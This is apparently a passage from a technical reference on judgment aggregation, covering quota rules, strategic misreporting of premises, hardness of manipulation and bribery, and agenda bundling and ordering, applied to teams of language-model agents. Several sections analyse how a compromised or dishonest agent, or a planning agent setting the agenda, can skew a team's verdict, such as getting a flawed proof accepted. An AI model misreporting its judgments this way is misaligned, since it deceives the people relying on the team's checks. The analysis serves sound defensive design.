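A group can require more than a simple majority instead of restricting the profiles, and accept that some questions will stay open. *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy* (List, Egré and Dietrich, 2026) applies judgment aggregation to vague language, treating rival interpretations of a word as voters, and restates a sufficient threshold. Let *z* be the number of propositions in the largest minimal inconsistent set on the agenda. If the group accepts a proposition only when more than (*z* − 1)/*z* of its members accept it, the propositions it accepts are always consistent.

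To see why, suppose the group accepted every proposition in some minimal inconsistent set. Fewer than 1/*z* of the members reject any given proposition, and the set contains at most *z* propositions, so the members who reject at least one make up less than the whole group. At least one member must then accept every proposition in the set, which no consistent member can do.

For an argument that is sound if and only if all its steps hold, the largest such set consists of all the steps plus the denial of the conclusion. Ten steps therefore give *z* = 11 and a quota above 10/11. The quota rises quickly with the length of the argument:

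| Steps in the argument | *z* | Quota must exceed | Votes needed out of 100 | Largest team that must be unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 67 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5/6 | 84 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 10/11 | 91 | 11 |
| 20 | 21 | 20/21 | 96 | 21 |

If the agents also vote on the connection rule, *z* increases by one.

A quota of exactly 10/11 is too low for ten steps. Suppose ten of eleven agents each reject a different step, while the eleventh accepts them all. Every step gets ten votes out of eleven, and so does the denial of the conclusion. The group therefore accepts all ten steps but denies the conclusion, the same inconsistency as in the tenure table.

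The quota can leave propositions undecided. The tenure committee has three members, so the quota requires unanimity, and the committee avoids contradiction only by deciding nothing about the teaching, the research or tenure.

Larger groups can accept every step of an argument and still leave its conclusion open. Suppose that 100 agents check a ten-step argument, 60 accept every step, and the other 40 each reject one step, with four agents rejecting each. Every step gets 96 votes, above the quota of 91, so the team accepts all ten. But only 60 agents accept the conclusion and 40 reject it, so the team leaves it open, although it follows from the steps the team accepted. List and colleagues note that only a quota of 100 percent guarantees that the group accepts every consequence of its judgments. In this example, unanimity would do so by leaving all ten steps undecided as well.

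A program must therefore not treat "undecided" as "no". If it did so here, the team would accept every step but reject the conclusion, which is the contradiction the quota was supposed to prevent. The team could avoid this by deriving the conclusion from the accepted steps, but it would then be using premise-based voting with a high quota. Voting on fewer, coarser steps lowers *z* but gives less information about where an argument fails.

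### What would align a team of agents

If agents are aligned, a team can settle every step and the conclusion by simple majority. Agents could plausibly be aligned when they differ only in strictness. Suppose five copies of one model, with instructions ranging from lenient to severe, judge the same argument. If they agree on which steps are shakier and differ only in how much doubt they tolerate, each step's supporters are all the agents up to some level of severity. The team's verdict is then the verdict of the third-strictest agent. List and colleagues describe a similar case in which people agree on what makes someone bald but draw the line at different amounts of hair. They call alignment "a very demanding condition" and see no reason to expect it when there are several sources of disagreement.

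Specialists with different blind spots are such a case. Suppose one agent knows statistics and rejects step two, another knows chemistry and rejects step one, and a generalist notices neither problem. Their votes match the tenure table exactly. Random errors can produce the same pattern in a team of identical agents, because one agent's errors need not fall on the steps that a stricter agent would reject. A larger team is more likely to contain an agent who does not fit on the line, but one such agent rarely changes the majority in a large team.

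Alignment is an awkward goal for a designer because much of the appeal of using several agents is that one may catch what another misses, and such differences break alignment. The majority in an aligned team agrees with the middle member on everything, so the vote does little more than identify that agent. This has some value if nobody knows beforehand how strict the agents should be, but less than most people expect from a team.

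Discussion might also produce alignment. Dietrich and List (2007) mention the hypothesis that deliberation leads people to see a problem in terms of one shared dimension, even if they still disagree about the answer. Debate could have this effect on a team of AI agents. It could also produce alignment by making the agents copy one another, which would be a worse reason.

Slavkovik noted in 2016 that restricted domains were unexplored in judgment aggregation compared with voting on rankings. List, Egré and Dietrich prove what follows from alignment, but they do not measure how often real groups of people or language models are aligned. A designer with records of step votes could start by looking for two steps where one agent accepts both, another only the first, another only the second and another neither. A team with such a pair of steps is not aligned, because an aligned team splits at a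 single point in the line on each step, and two such points divide the line into at most three parts. Finding no such pair does not prove alignment, since the three members in the tenure table have none and are still not aligned.

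## Game theory of misreporting a premise

Member 3 of the tenure committee thinks the candidate is weak at teaching but good at research, and so opposes tenure. Under premise-based voting, member 3's honest yes on research helps to grant it. If members 1 and 2 vote honestly, a false vote on research reverses the verdict:

| Member 3's vote on research | Group on teaching | Group on research | Tenure |
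|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (honest) | Good, by 2 to 1 | Good, by 2 to 1 | Granted |
| No (false) | Good, by 2 to 1 | Weak, by 2 to 1 | Denied |

Member 2 could block tenure in the same way by voting falsely against the teaching premise. Member 1 supports tenure and has no reason to lie. Nobody gains by lying under conclusion-based voting, because a member who opposes tenure can only vote against it. Dietrich and List developed a general theory of this kind of manipulation in their 2007 paper and credit John Ferejohn with noticing it informally.

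### Opportunity and incentive

The committee agrees with member 3 only about the research after an honest vote, and only about tenure after the lie. Whether member 3 gains by lying depends on what member 3 cares about, so Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate from the incentive to do so.

The opportunity to manipulate depends only on the rule, and a rule that offers it is called manipulable. The incentive also depends on the member's preferences over the judgments the group might reach. A rule is *strategy-proof* for a type of preference if members with such preferences never gain by misreporting, however the others vote.

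An *outcome-oriented* member cares only about the group's conclusion, which makes sense if only the conclusion has consequences. A *reason-oriented* member cares only about the group's judgments on the premises, perhaps because they will set precedents. Advocates of deliberative democracy often expect people to be reason-oriented, while economists more often assume they are outcome-oriented. Dietrich and List treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

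Premise-based voting is strategy-proof for reason-oriented members, because nobody can manipulate the majority votes on the premises. It is not strategy-proof for outcome-oriented members, as the table shows. Conclusion-based voting is strategy-proof for both types, but this means little for reason-oriented members, since the group makes no judgment on the premises.

Dietrich and List also consider members who want the group to match their own judgments on a given set of propositions, and who never object to one more match. They prove that a rule is strategy-proof for such members exactly when nobody has an opportunity to manipulate it on those propositions.

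People may want a group to reject a claim they believe is true. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet, but who will pay higher taxes if the group agrees. Even a dictatorship is not strategy-proof with such preferences, because the owner, as dictator, would report a false belief.

Someone may also want the group to answer every question correctly and still vote against their own belief on one. Suppose an engineer believes that a bridge needs new cables and a new deck, but thinks that replacing only one of them wastes money. If colleagues are sure to vote against the new deck, the engineer has a reason to vote against the cables too. Majority voting on the two questions offers no opportunity for manipulation in Dietrich and List's sense, but the engineer still has a reason to misreport a belief.

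A compromised language-model agent is in the oil owner's position, since its votes may follow an attacker's goal instead of its own assessment of the steps. Conclusion-based voting doesn't protect against this, because the agent can vote directly for the wrong answer. It does remove the advantage that a member who sincerely opposes the conclusion can get by lying about the premises.

### Why both procedures reach the same verdict

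Premise-based and conclusion-based voting have equilibria that lead to the same conclusion if every member is outcome-oriented. The proof relies on *weakly dominant* strategies, which do at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the other members do.

Under an "and" rule with any number of premises, voting no on every premise is weakly dominant for a member who wants the conclusion rejected. Changing one of those votes to yes can only help that premise pass, which can only help the conclusion. By the same reasoning, voting yes on every premise is weakly dominant for a member who wants the conclusion accepted.

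If everyone votes this way, members who support the conclusion vote yes on every premise, and the others vote no on all of them. If the supporters are a majority, every premise passes and the group accepts the conclusion. Otherwise every premise fails and the group rejects it. Conclusion-based voting gives the same verdict, because an honest vote is weakly dominant there and the conclusion passes exactly when a majority supports it.

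In the tenure case, members 2 and 3 vote no on both premises, so each premise fails two to one and the committee denies tenure. Under an "or" rule, supporters of the conclusion vote yes on every premise and opponents vote no on every premise. The rest of the proof is the same.

Under an "and" rule, anyone who accepts the conclusion also accepts every premise. If a majority accept the conclusion, their honest votes carry every premise, however the others vote. Members who reject the conclusion can therefore defeat it by misreporting a premise only when at least half the members reject it.

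The harm is to the group's stated reasons. The committee would tell the candidate that both the teaching and the research were weak, although two of its three members think well of each. Pettit wanted groups to vote on premises so that critics could challenge the grounds of a decision, but here the grounds are false. A designer who uses step-level voting to find where an argument fails would have the same problem, because the record would show ten bad steps when the agents had found only one.

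The proof assumes only that members know which outcome they want. They do not need to guess how the others will vote, because voting no on every premise is never worse for a member who opposes the conclusion. Uncertainty about the other votes can discourage manipulation in other settings, but it does little to prevent it here.

Several of its other assumptions are less secure. Members must have no stake in the premises and lose nothing by lying. They must also choose weakly dominant strategies even when their votes make no difference. Without this requirement, stranger equilibria appear. For example, three members who all support tenure could all vote no on both premises, and none would have a reason to switch because no one member could change the result.

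Mixed motives matter more in practice. Suppose that members 2 and 3 each count the right verdict on tenure as worth two points, and the right group judgment on each premise as worth one. Member 1 votes yes throughout. Member 3's points, by this reference's arithmetic, are:

| | Member 2 is honest | Member 2 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Member 3 is honest | 1 | 4 |
| Member 3 lies | 2 | 3 |

Member 2's points follow the same pattern. If member 2 lies about the teaching, the committee finds weak teaching, good research and no tenure, which is what member 3 believes. Each opponent of tenure would therefore like the other to lie, as in the game of chicken, where each driver hopes that the other will swerve.

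In two of the equilibria, one of them lies and the committee denies tenure. In a third, each lies with probability one half, so a quarter of the time both are honest and the committee grants tenure. Conclusion-based voting would always deny it, so the two procedures can now give different results.

### Which premise to misreport

Sometimes a member can cast only one false vote, perhaps because they must defend each one in discussion. Suppose the member wants an "and" conclusion rejected, and the others vote independently of one another and from premise to premise. For each premise, let *Y* be the probability that it passes if this member votes yes, and *N* the probability that it passes if they vote no.

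The probability that the group accepts the conclusion is the product of these figures over all the premises. A false no on one premise replaces its *Y* with its *N*, which multiplies the product by *N*/*Y*. The best target is therefore the premise with the smallest *N*/*Y*. Premises that the member honestly rejects contribute the same factor either way, so they do not affect the choice.

With three voters, suppose each of the other two independently accepts a premise with probability *p*. If the member votes yes, the premise passes unless both of the others reject it, so *Y* = 1 − (1 − *p*)² = *p*(2 − *p*). If the member votes no, both must accept it, so *N* = *p*². The ratio *N*/*Y* = *p*/(2 − *p*) rises with *p*, so the member should lie about the premise that the others support least.

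The same holds in a larger committee with an odd number of members. A no vote changes the result for a premise that would otherwise pass only if exactly half of the other members accept it. The more likely the others are to accept the premise, the smaller the share of passing votes that are this close, and the less a member gains by voting no.

Suppose that the two colleagues each accept the teaching with probability 0.9 and the research with probability 0.6. This reference's arithmetic gives:

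| The member's votes | Calculation | Probability of tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Yes on both | 0.99 × 0.84 | 0.83 |
| No on teaching only | 0.81 × 0.84 | 0.68 |
| No on research only | 0.99 × 0.36 | 0.36 |
| No on both | 0.81 × 0.36 | 0.29 |

Lying about the research alone has most of the effect of lying about both the research and the teaching. The second lie lowers the probability of tenure only from 0.36 to 0.29.

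The member may do better to lie about the premise on which his or her vote is less likely to be pivotal. Suppose each colleague accepts one premise with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.1. The member's vote is pivotal on the first premise half of the time and on the second only 18 percent of the time. Yet a no on the first lowers the probability that the group accepts the conclusion from 0.14 to 0.05, while a no on the second lowers it to below 0.01. A lie about one premise has no effect if the other premise fails anyway, so a lie about the stronger premise often has no effect because the weaker one is likely to fail.

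The rule can also fail when the others' votes are not independent. Suppose that the two colleagues always agree about the teaching and accept it with probability 0.6. When they accept it, they split over the research, and when they reject it, they both accept the research. The teaching then has less average support than the research (0.6 against 0.7). But a false no on the teaching changes nothing, because the colleagues either both accept the teaching and outvote the no, or both reject the teaching anyway. A false no on the research cuts the probability of tenure from 0.6 to zero. Two copies of one language model could well agree on one step and split on another, so an attacker who knew how their votes were correlated would do better than one who knew only their average support for each step.

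### Blocking a verdict and securing one

Under an "and" rule, a member who wants to block the conclusion needs only one premise to fail, while a member who wants to secure it needs every premise to pass and cannot pass one that the others have already voted down. In the table above, a member who believed both premises false but wanted tenure anyway could raise the probability of tenure from 0.29 to at most 0.83 by falsely voting yes on both.

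Blocking a conclusion is also easier when the argument has more premises, and getting it accepted is easier when the other members are likely to accept each premise. By this reference's arithmetic, if two colleagues each accept each of two premises with probability 0.5, a member who wants rejection (a blocker) gets it 94 percent of the time, while a member who wants acceptance (a supporter) gets it 56 percent of the time. With ten premises and the same probability, the blocker almost always succeeds and the supporter succeeds about 6 percent of the time. With two premises and a probability of 0.9, the blocker succeeds only 34 percent of the time and the supporter 98 percent.

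Under an "or" rule the positions reverse, because any one premise is enough to establish the conclusion, and it is blocked only if every premise fails. In the retrial case, premise-based voting denies a retrial that two of the three judges want. If the judge who objects only to the evidence falsely votes that the confession was forced, that ground passes by two to one and the court must order a retrial.

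The best single lie also reverses for an "or" conclusion. Accepting one premise is enough to accept the conclusion, so a member who wants it accepted should cast a false yes on the premise that the others support most. If two colleagues each accept the first ground with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.1, a false yes on the first raises the probability of a retrial from 0.17 to 0.64, while a false yes on the second raises it only to 0.32.

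### Leverage over ten steps

Now suppose that a team of agents checks a ten-step argument, which it accepts only if every step holds. Every other agent accepts each step with probability 0.9, independently. The table, again this reference's arithmetic, compares what happens if one agent supports the argument throughout with what happens if it opposes the argument throughout:

| Team | Procedure | Acceptance if the agent votes yes | Acceptance if the agent votes no | Difference |
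|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents | Premise-based | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Three agents | Conclusion-based | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Five agents | Premise-based | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Five agents | Conclusion-based | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.31 |

One agent has more leverage under premise-based voting than under conclusion-based voting, especially in a team of three. If one agent in that team votes no, the team accepts the conclusion with probability 0.12 under either procedure, because both of the other agents must then accept all ten steps, which has a probability of 0.9 to the power of 20.

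In the team of five, three of the other four agents must vote to accept in order to outvote the hostile agent. Under premise-based voting, these can be a different three at each step, whereas under conclusion-based voting the same three must accept the whole argument. The hostile agent changes the outcome more often under premise-based voting, but the team still accepts the argument 58 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent under conclusion-based voting. If the argument is sound, the team is therefore better off after the attack under premise-based voting.

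These figures describe an agent that could sincerely have accepted every step. If an agent doubts one step and votes honestly, acceptance under premise-based voting falls to 0.74 in a team of three and 0.92 in a team of five. By lying about the other nine steps, the agent can lower it further, to 0.12 in the team of three and 0.58 in the team of five. Under conclusion-based voting, its honest vote is already against the argument, so lying gains it nothing.

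For a team that checks proofs or computer code, a lie that gets a bad argument accepted may be more dangerous. Suppose that one of the ten steps is flawed, and that each of two honest agents accepts it with probability 0.3 and each sound step with probability 0.9. A third agent recognises the flaw but wants the argument to pass. By voting yes on the flawed step, it raises the probability of acceptance from 0.08 to 0.47 under premise-based voting, and from 0.01 to 0.22 under conclusion-based voting. Getting every step accepted is usually harder than getting one rejected, but here the other nine steps are likely to pass, so the dishonest agent has to change the result on only one.

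These numbers rely on the agents voting independently. If the two other agents in a team of three always vote alike, they outvote the third on every question, and it has no leverage under either procedure. Teams built from copies of one model probably fall between these two cases, so a hostile member's leverage depends on how often the copies disagree.

### Whether lying is too hard to work out

A rule that members can manipulate in principle may be safe in practice if no one can work out which lie to tell. Computer scientists have tested this idea by asking how hard it is to find such a lie. A proposed solution to an *NP-complete* problem is quick to check, but no known method finds a solution quickly in every case, and most researchers believe none exists.

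Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, proved that manipulating premise-based voting is NP-complete, although computing its result is easy. They assumed that members have *Hamming-distance preferences*, meaning each member wants the group's judgments to differ from their own on as few propositions as possible, with premises and conclusions counting equally.

The proof uses a case with three agents in which the third agent's votes decide every premise in a long formula. That agent wants a conclusion that the group will accept only if the formula is true. To find a useful lie, it must find a combination of yes and no votes that makes the formula true, which is the NP-complete problem of satisfiability. The agenda also contains many copies of the conclusion in slightly different wording, so that winning the conclusion outweighs the premises the agent has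 to give up.

The result does not hold without those copies. Suppose the agenda has only one conclusion. Wherever a member's vote decides a premise, an honest vote makes the group agree with the member. Any lie that changes the verdict must make the group disagree with the member on at least one premise, and it gains agreement on at most one conclusion. So a member with Hamming-distance preferences never gains from lying on such an agenda, including the tenure committee's. A member has a reason to lie there only if they care more about the verdict than about any one premise.

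When a conclusion requires every premise to pass, a member who cares only about defeating it can vote no on all of them without knowing the other votes. A member who knows the other votes and wants to tell only one lie can look for a premise that passes by a single vote. Neither strategy becomes hard to work out as the argument gets longer.

The distance-based rule, which adopts the consistent judgment set with the smallest total distance from the members' own, gives no more protection here. An opponent of the conclusion can vote no on it and on every premise, which is as far as possible from accepting everything. This ballot puts acceptance at the greatest possible disadvantage against every judgment set that rejects the conclusion, so the opponent does not need to work out which of those sets is likely to win.

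For general agendas, the distance-based rule, also called the Kemeny procedure, is computationally even harder to manipulate than premise-based voting. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (De Haan, 2016) showed that checking whether a proposed lie works can require solving an NP-complete problem. The same is true of *bribery*, in which an outsider dictates several members' votes, and of *control*, in which an organizer adds or removes questions. Choosing the premises can also steer a group, even if everyone votes honestly.

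*Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation*, by Conati, Niskanen and colleagues, extends the results on manipulation and bribery to four more rules. They also published software that solves such problems and tested it on standard voting data. The software can't solve every case, but it solves some, so a worst-case result is weak evidence of safety. De Haan, and separately Endriss and colleagues, give similar warnings about their own theorems.

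Researchers have also studied bribery and control in premise-based voting. *Complexity of manipulation and bribery in judgment aggregation* (Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, 2015) extended the analysis to rules that require a set quota of votes for each premise, and considered members who want to influence only some of the group's judgments. *Computational Aspects of Manipulation and Control in Judgment Aggregation*, by the same group, introduced control by bundling judges, in which an organizer has different judges decide different premises. This kind of control is also computationally hard in general.

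The most relevant study for a team with simple connection rules is Bredereck and Luo (2024), *Complexity of Manipulation and Bribery in Premise-Based Judgment Aggregation with Simple Formulas*. Earlier proofs that manipulation is hard relied on long or complicated conclusions. Bredereck and Luo found that several forms of manipulation that are hard in general become easy when each conclusion is a short "or" statement. Their results also apply to short "and" statements, because denying an "or" statement amounts to asserting an "and" statement.

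Hamming-distance manipulation remains NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) when each conclusion joins three unnegated premises with "or", but it is easy when each joins two. Bribery is hard even with two, unless the number of members the briber can bribe is fixed. The difficulty comes from having many conclusions that share premises, so it doesn't arise when the group votes on a single argument with one conclusion. Each lie gives up one premise but may win several conclusions, so the manipulator has to find a small set of lies that wins many conclusions.

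Bribery to block a single "and" verdict is also simple. The briber finds the premise with the thinnest majority and bribes enough of its supporters to defeat it. Securing the verdict takes more work, because members may have rejected different premises, and the briber must find a set of members whose changed votes would give every premise a majority. But a team of five agents has only 32 subsets, so a computer can quickly try bribing each one. The theorems describe how the work grows as the problem grows, so they have little bearing on small teams.

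Bredereck and Luo consider the cases that stay hard helpful to an organizer who fears bribery, and the cases that become easy helpful to one who fears mistakes. With simple conclusions, an organizer can quickly check whether one faulty set of judgments could have changed the result. When a team votes by majority, a member's vote decides a premise exactly when the others split evenly on it. A program that records the votes can therefore list the premises that one agent's vote decided and send them to a person for review before the team acts on the verdict.

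## Theorems on choosing and ordering the premises

A chair can reverse the tenure committee's decision without voting or changing anyone's mind. Under premise-based voting, the candidate's teaching and research each pass by two votes to one, and the committee grants tenure. Suppose the chair instead asks only whether the candidate is good at both. Only member 1 says yes, so this merged premise fails by two to one and the committee denies tenure. Although the committee still votes on a premise and applies the university's rule, the merged premise means the same as the conclusion, so premise-based voting has become conclusion-based voting.

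Slavkovik calls this kind of move a bundling attack and notes that studying it requires a model of how the agenda comes about. Most of the theory takes the agenda as given.

The chair can decide whether to merge or split premises without knowing how the members will vote. When a verdict requires every premise, anyone who accepts a merged premise also accepts each of its parts, so merging can lose votes but never gain them. A chair who wants the verdict to fail should therefore merge the premises, and one who wants it to pass should split them. When any one premise is enough, the reverse is true, which is how Pettit's merged question, "bad evidence or forced confession", would secure the retrial.

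The choice matters more when an argument is long. Suppose that three agents check an argument made of ten small claims, and that each agent accepts each claim with probability 0.9, independently. An agent accepts a step if it accepts every claim in the step, and the team accepts the argument if every step wins a majority:

| Grouping of the ten claims | Probability that the team accepts the argument |
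|---|---|
| Ten steps of one claim | 0.75 |
| Five steps of two claims | 0.61 |
| Two steps of five claims | 0.40 |
| One step of ten claims | 0.28 |

Whenever the team would accept the argument as one step, it would also accept it as ten steps. The probability that the verdict depends on the grouping is therefore 0.75 − 0.28 = 0.47.

### When the choice of questions changes the answer

*Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) begins with the board of a central bank. Member 1 expects economic growth and inflation. Member 2 expects neither, but accepts that growth would bring inflation. Member 3 expects growth without inflation. The chair wants the board to conclude that there will be inflation, and knows that a direct vote on this would fail by two to one. So the chair asks whether the economy will grow and whether growth implies inflation. Each proposition passes by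 two to one, and together they imply that there will be inflation.

Dietrich asks which voting rules prevent such reversals. He assumes that each member's opinions stay the same whatever the agenda, and that the group has a rule for every agenda the chair could set. An agenda's *scope* is every proposition settled by any complete and consistent set of answers to it. Tenure, for example, is in the scope of an agenda that asks only about teaching and research. He defines three conditions.

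*Basic agenda-insensitivity* requires the group to answer a question the same way on every agenda that includes it. The distance-based rule violates this condition. Under this rule, the seven-member committee judges the research weak when tenure is on the agenda. If the chair asks only about teaching and research, the committee follows the majority on each and judges the research good.

*Full agenda-insensitivity* also applies to answers that the group only implies. Majority voting violates it in the tenure case, where the group's answers on teaching and research imply that the candidate should get tenure, but a direct vote denies it.

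*Focal agenda-insensitivity* protects only the propositions that every member accepts, whether or not they are on the agenda. Majority voting also violates this condition in the example of the employee-owned company, where the answers on the three premises imply a pay sacrifice that every worker rejects. Dietrich considers such reversals particularly bad because they overrule everyone.

### Why immunity leads to a dictator

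Each condition corresponds to a requirement on the voting rule. Basic insensitivity holds exactly when the rule for each agenda satisfies independence and the rules for different agendas are compatible. The rules are compatible if, whenever the chair adds questions, the members could answer the new ones in a way that leaves the group's earlier answers unchanged.

For rules that adopt any judgment set all members share, focal insensitivity is equivalent to *implicit consensus preservation*, which requires the group to accept everything in the agenda's scope that all its members accept, even if nobody asks about it. The group's judgment set must therefore always match at least one member's, though not always the same member's. If it matched nobody's, the group would accept a combination of answers that every member rejects.

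Dietrich proves that independence and implicit consensus preservation together force a dictatorship on every agenda except two kinds:

- A *tiny* agenda has at most two questions. Majority voting works here, because any two majorities share a member, and the group's two answers are that member's answers.
- A *nested* agenda is a chain in which each proposition implies the next, such as "prices will rise by at most 1 percent", "by at most 2 percent" and so on. Majority voting works here as well, because the group's answers are those of the middle member.

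The theorem applies even to questions with no logical connection, which the earlier impossibility theorems do not cover. Suppose that a group of three must judge whether it is sunny, whether it is warm and whether it is windy, and that each member answers yes to a different two of these questions. Majority voting gives yes to all three, although every member believes that at least one answer is no.

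This example shows where the dictator comes from. Call a set of members winning on a question if the group adopts their answer when everyone else gives the opposite one. Suppose one set wins on "sunny" and another on "warm", and only the members in both sets say it is windy. If the group answered that it was not windy, no member would agree with all three of its answers, so the group must answer that it is windy. Overlaps of winning sets therefore also win, and, as in the proof about systematicity, the winning sets shrink until one person decides everything.

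Full insensitivity is even more restrictive. On any agenda with at least two questions, only a dictatorship or a rule that gives the same group judgment however people vote can satisfy it. Basic insensitivity alone is less restrictive. Among rules that adopt any judgment set everyone shares, it forces a dictatorship only when the chair can set an agenda with tight logical links, such as a ranking of three or more options.

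Even together, basic and focal insensitivity would not protect the tenure candidate. Majority voting meets both conditions if the chair may ask any single question or ask about teaching and research together. But the chair can still reverse the decision by merging the premises, because the committee is not unanimous about tenure.

### When earlier answers bind later ones

Groups often settle questions one at a time and treat the earlier answers as binding. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002, final version 2004) analyses this practice. The group takes the questions in a fixed order. If its earlier answers already imply an answer to the next question, it adopts that answer even if the majority disagrees. Otherwise it follows the majority. This keeps the group's answers consistent, but they may be *path-dependent*, meaning that they depend on the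 order of the questions.

Dietrich and List give a suitable example in their 2026 paper. Three experts consider whether greenhouse gases will exceed a certain concentration by 2050 (*p*), whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do ("if *p* then *q*"), and whether it will be ice-free (*q*). Expert 1 accepts all three propositions, expert 2 accepts only *p*, and expert 3 accepts only "if *p* then *q*". Majorities therefore accept *p* and "if *p* then *q*" but reject *q*. The order of the votes then determines which majority loses:

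| Order of the questions | *p* | If *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p*, "if *p* then *q*", *q* | Yes | Yes | Yes (by inference) |
| *p*, *q*, "if *p* then *q*" | Yes | No (by inference) | No |
| *q*, "if *p* then *q*", *p* | No (by inference) | Yes | No |

The panel overrules its majority on whichever question comes last. The three outcomes match the three experts' judgment sets, so any expert who could choose the order could make the panel adopt all of his or her own views.

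List proves that deciding questions in two different orders can lead to opposite answers on some question exactly when the results of the group's separate votes on each question are inconsistent. He also proves that a group cannot always avoid this path dependence if it lets members hold any consistent set of opinions, counts members equally, applies the same voting rule to every question and always settles them all.

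The order of votes can even lead a group to a decision that every member opposes. In one of List's examples, three ministers each want to raise spending in two of three areas (education, health and defence), and each favours a different pair. All agree that raising spending in all three would require higher taxes, and all oppose higher taxes. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the increase, approve more spending on education and health, and must then reject more spending on defence. If they vote on spending first, each spending increase passes by two to one, and the government must raise taxes.

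Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, describe a government deciding whether to act against a country that may have weapons of mass destruction. Majorities of the ministers believe that the country has no such weapons, that action is right if and only if it has them, and that action is right. If the ministers settle the facts and the principle first, they conclude that they should not act. If they settle the action and the principle first, they conclude that the weapons exist. Dietrich and List find the second result more disturbing because the ministers infer a fact from what they want to do.

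Whoever sets the order still has limited power. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011), in *The Condorcet set*, show that some order of majority votes produces an outcome exactly when no other consistent outcome agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more. In the climate example, no order leads the panel to reject *p* but accept *q*, because that outcome agrees with the majority only on "if *p* then *q*", while accepting all three propositions also agrees with it on *p*. But in some problems, including rankings, the votes can split so that, for any question, one order produces a yes and another a no.

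Fixing the order in advance doesn't ensure that people vote honestly. Suppose the ministers always vote on taxes first and defence spending last. The minister who wants to spend more on health and defence can vote against the health increase to keep the defence increase affordable. Dietrich and List show that, under mild conditions, sequential voting is strategy-proof exactly when the order never affects the outcome.

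### Who sets the agenda in a team of agents

In a team of language-model agents, the chair's powers may belong to an agent or program that never votes. For example, a planning agent that divides a task into steps chooses how the claims are grouped. If the reviewing agents accept a step only when every claim in it is right, steps with many claims are more likely to be rejected, as in the table of ten claims.

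But a reviewer might instead accept a long step when most of it looks right. Merging can then help a bad argument. Suppose five agents review three claims. Two agents reject all three claims, and the other three agents each accept a different pair. Every claim fails by three votes to two, but if the planner merges them into one step, the three agents who accept two of the claims approve it.

*Bundling Attacks in Judgment Aggregation* (Alon, Falik and colleagues, 2013) studies this kind of bundling when the issues are independent. It assumes that judges approve a bundle if they support at least half of the issues in it. When there are many issues and each judge agrees with the chair on each one with probability at least one half, the chair can almost always win every issue by bundling. If the probability is below one half, the chair usually can't win even one issue, unless there are very few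 judges relative to the number of issues.

A chair can also use bundles to block popular proposals. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) gives an example in which seven voters unanimously reject a bundle of nine proposals, although seven of the nine have majority support. The voters are assumed to weigh all the issues equally and judge each one independently. Steps in a proof do not fit this assumption well, since one false step can invalidate the rest.

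The program that schedules the votes can choose their order. If it passes accepted steps to later agents as settled facts, the team is using List's sequential procedure. Suppose the agents first vote that the whole argument is sound. A sound argument has no bad steps, so the program can then infer that every step holds, and an agent that later finds an error can no longer change the result.

If agents solve a problem separately, a program must also decide which of their steps count as the same. Suppose two of five agents write that a counter falls by one on every pass, and two others write only that it falls. If the program treats these as different claims, neither has a majority. If it merges them under the stronger wording, it counts two votes for "by one" that no agent cast. The accurate count gives four votes to the weaker claim and two to the stronger, but the program has to recognise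 that the stronger claim implies the weaker.

Letting the agents vote on which steps match can recreate the original paradox. Suppose that agent 1 thinks steps A, B and C all make the same claim, agent 2 matches only A with B, and agent 3 matches only B with C. Majorities match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. If the program compares A with C last, it puts all three steps together. If it compares A with C first, it keeps those two apart and adds B to whichever one it compares B with next. Nehring and colleagues find that when items are sorted into classes, slight inconsistencies can make every answer depend on the order.

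### The agenda writer's power and a voter's

An agenda writer can reverse a result even when the vote isn't close enough for any single voter to change it. Suppose each of the three workers in the company has 99 colleagues who share his or her views. Each premise passes by 200 to 100, so at least 50 voters would have to switch to defeat one. Yet whoever writes the agenda can choose between approving the pay sacrifice and rejecting it by 300 to 0, even though a program that looks for pivotal votes would find none.

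However, the agenda writer depends on existing disagreements. If two members of the tenure committee accept everything and the third rejects everything, grouping or reordering the questions makes no difference, but either supporter could still reverse the decision with a false vote.

Dietrich assumes that members' opinions do not depend on the agenda, but a language model might judge the same claim differently when it appears alone and when it appears inside a long step. A planner that writes the agenda could use this to change the votes as well as how the program combines them.

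### Remedies and their costs

Fixing the agenda before anyone knows the agents' opinions stops its writer from tailoring it to the votes, but it also stops the team from adding a question that occurs to an agent while solving the problem. The writer can still gain an advantage by splitting or merging steps, because that requires no knowledge of the votes. A designer could limit this by requiring one claim per step, but the team would then have to vote more often, and arguments would pass more easily than with coarser steps.

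Another remedy is to test the verdict under several decompositions. Ten claims in a fixed order can be grouped into steps in 512 ways, but if each agent accepts a merged step only when it accepts every claim in it, the team needs to test only two groupings, the whole argument as one step and each claim as its own step. If a majority accepts the whole argument, the same agents accept every claim, so every grouping passes. If any claim fails on its own, every step that contains it fails too, so every grouping fails. The verdict can therefore depend on the grouping only when all the claims pass separately but the whole argument fails. The team still needs a rule, or a person, to decide such cases. The two tests also don't show whether splitting the claims further or rewording them would change the verdict.

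To guard against order effects, the program can collect votes on every question before it infers anything. If the majority answers are consistent, every order gives the same result. If they conflict, the program can report this, although a dishonest agent could then stall the team by causing a conflict. The program could also draw the order at random, which removes the scheduler's control but leaves the verdict partly to chance. Always voting on the premises first is more principled, but agents can then misreport a premise to change the verdict.

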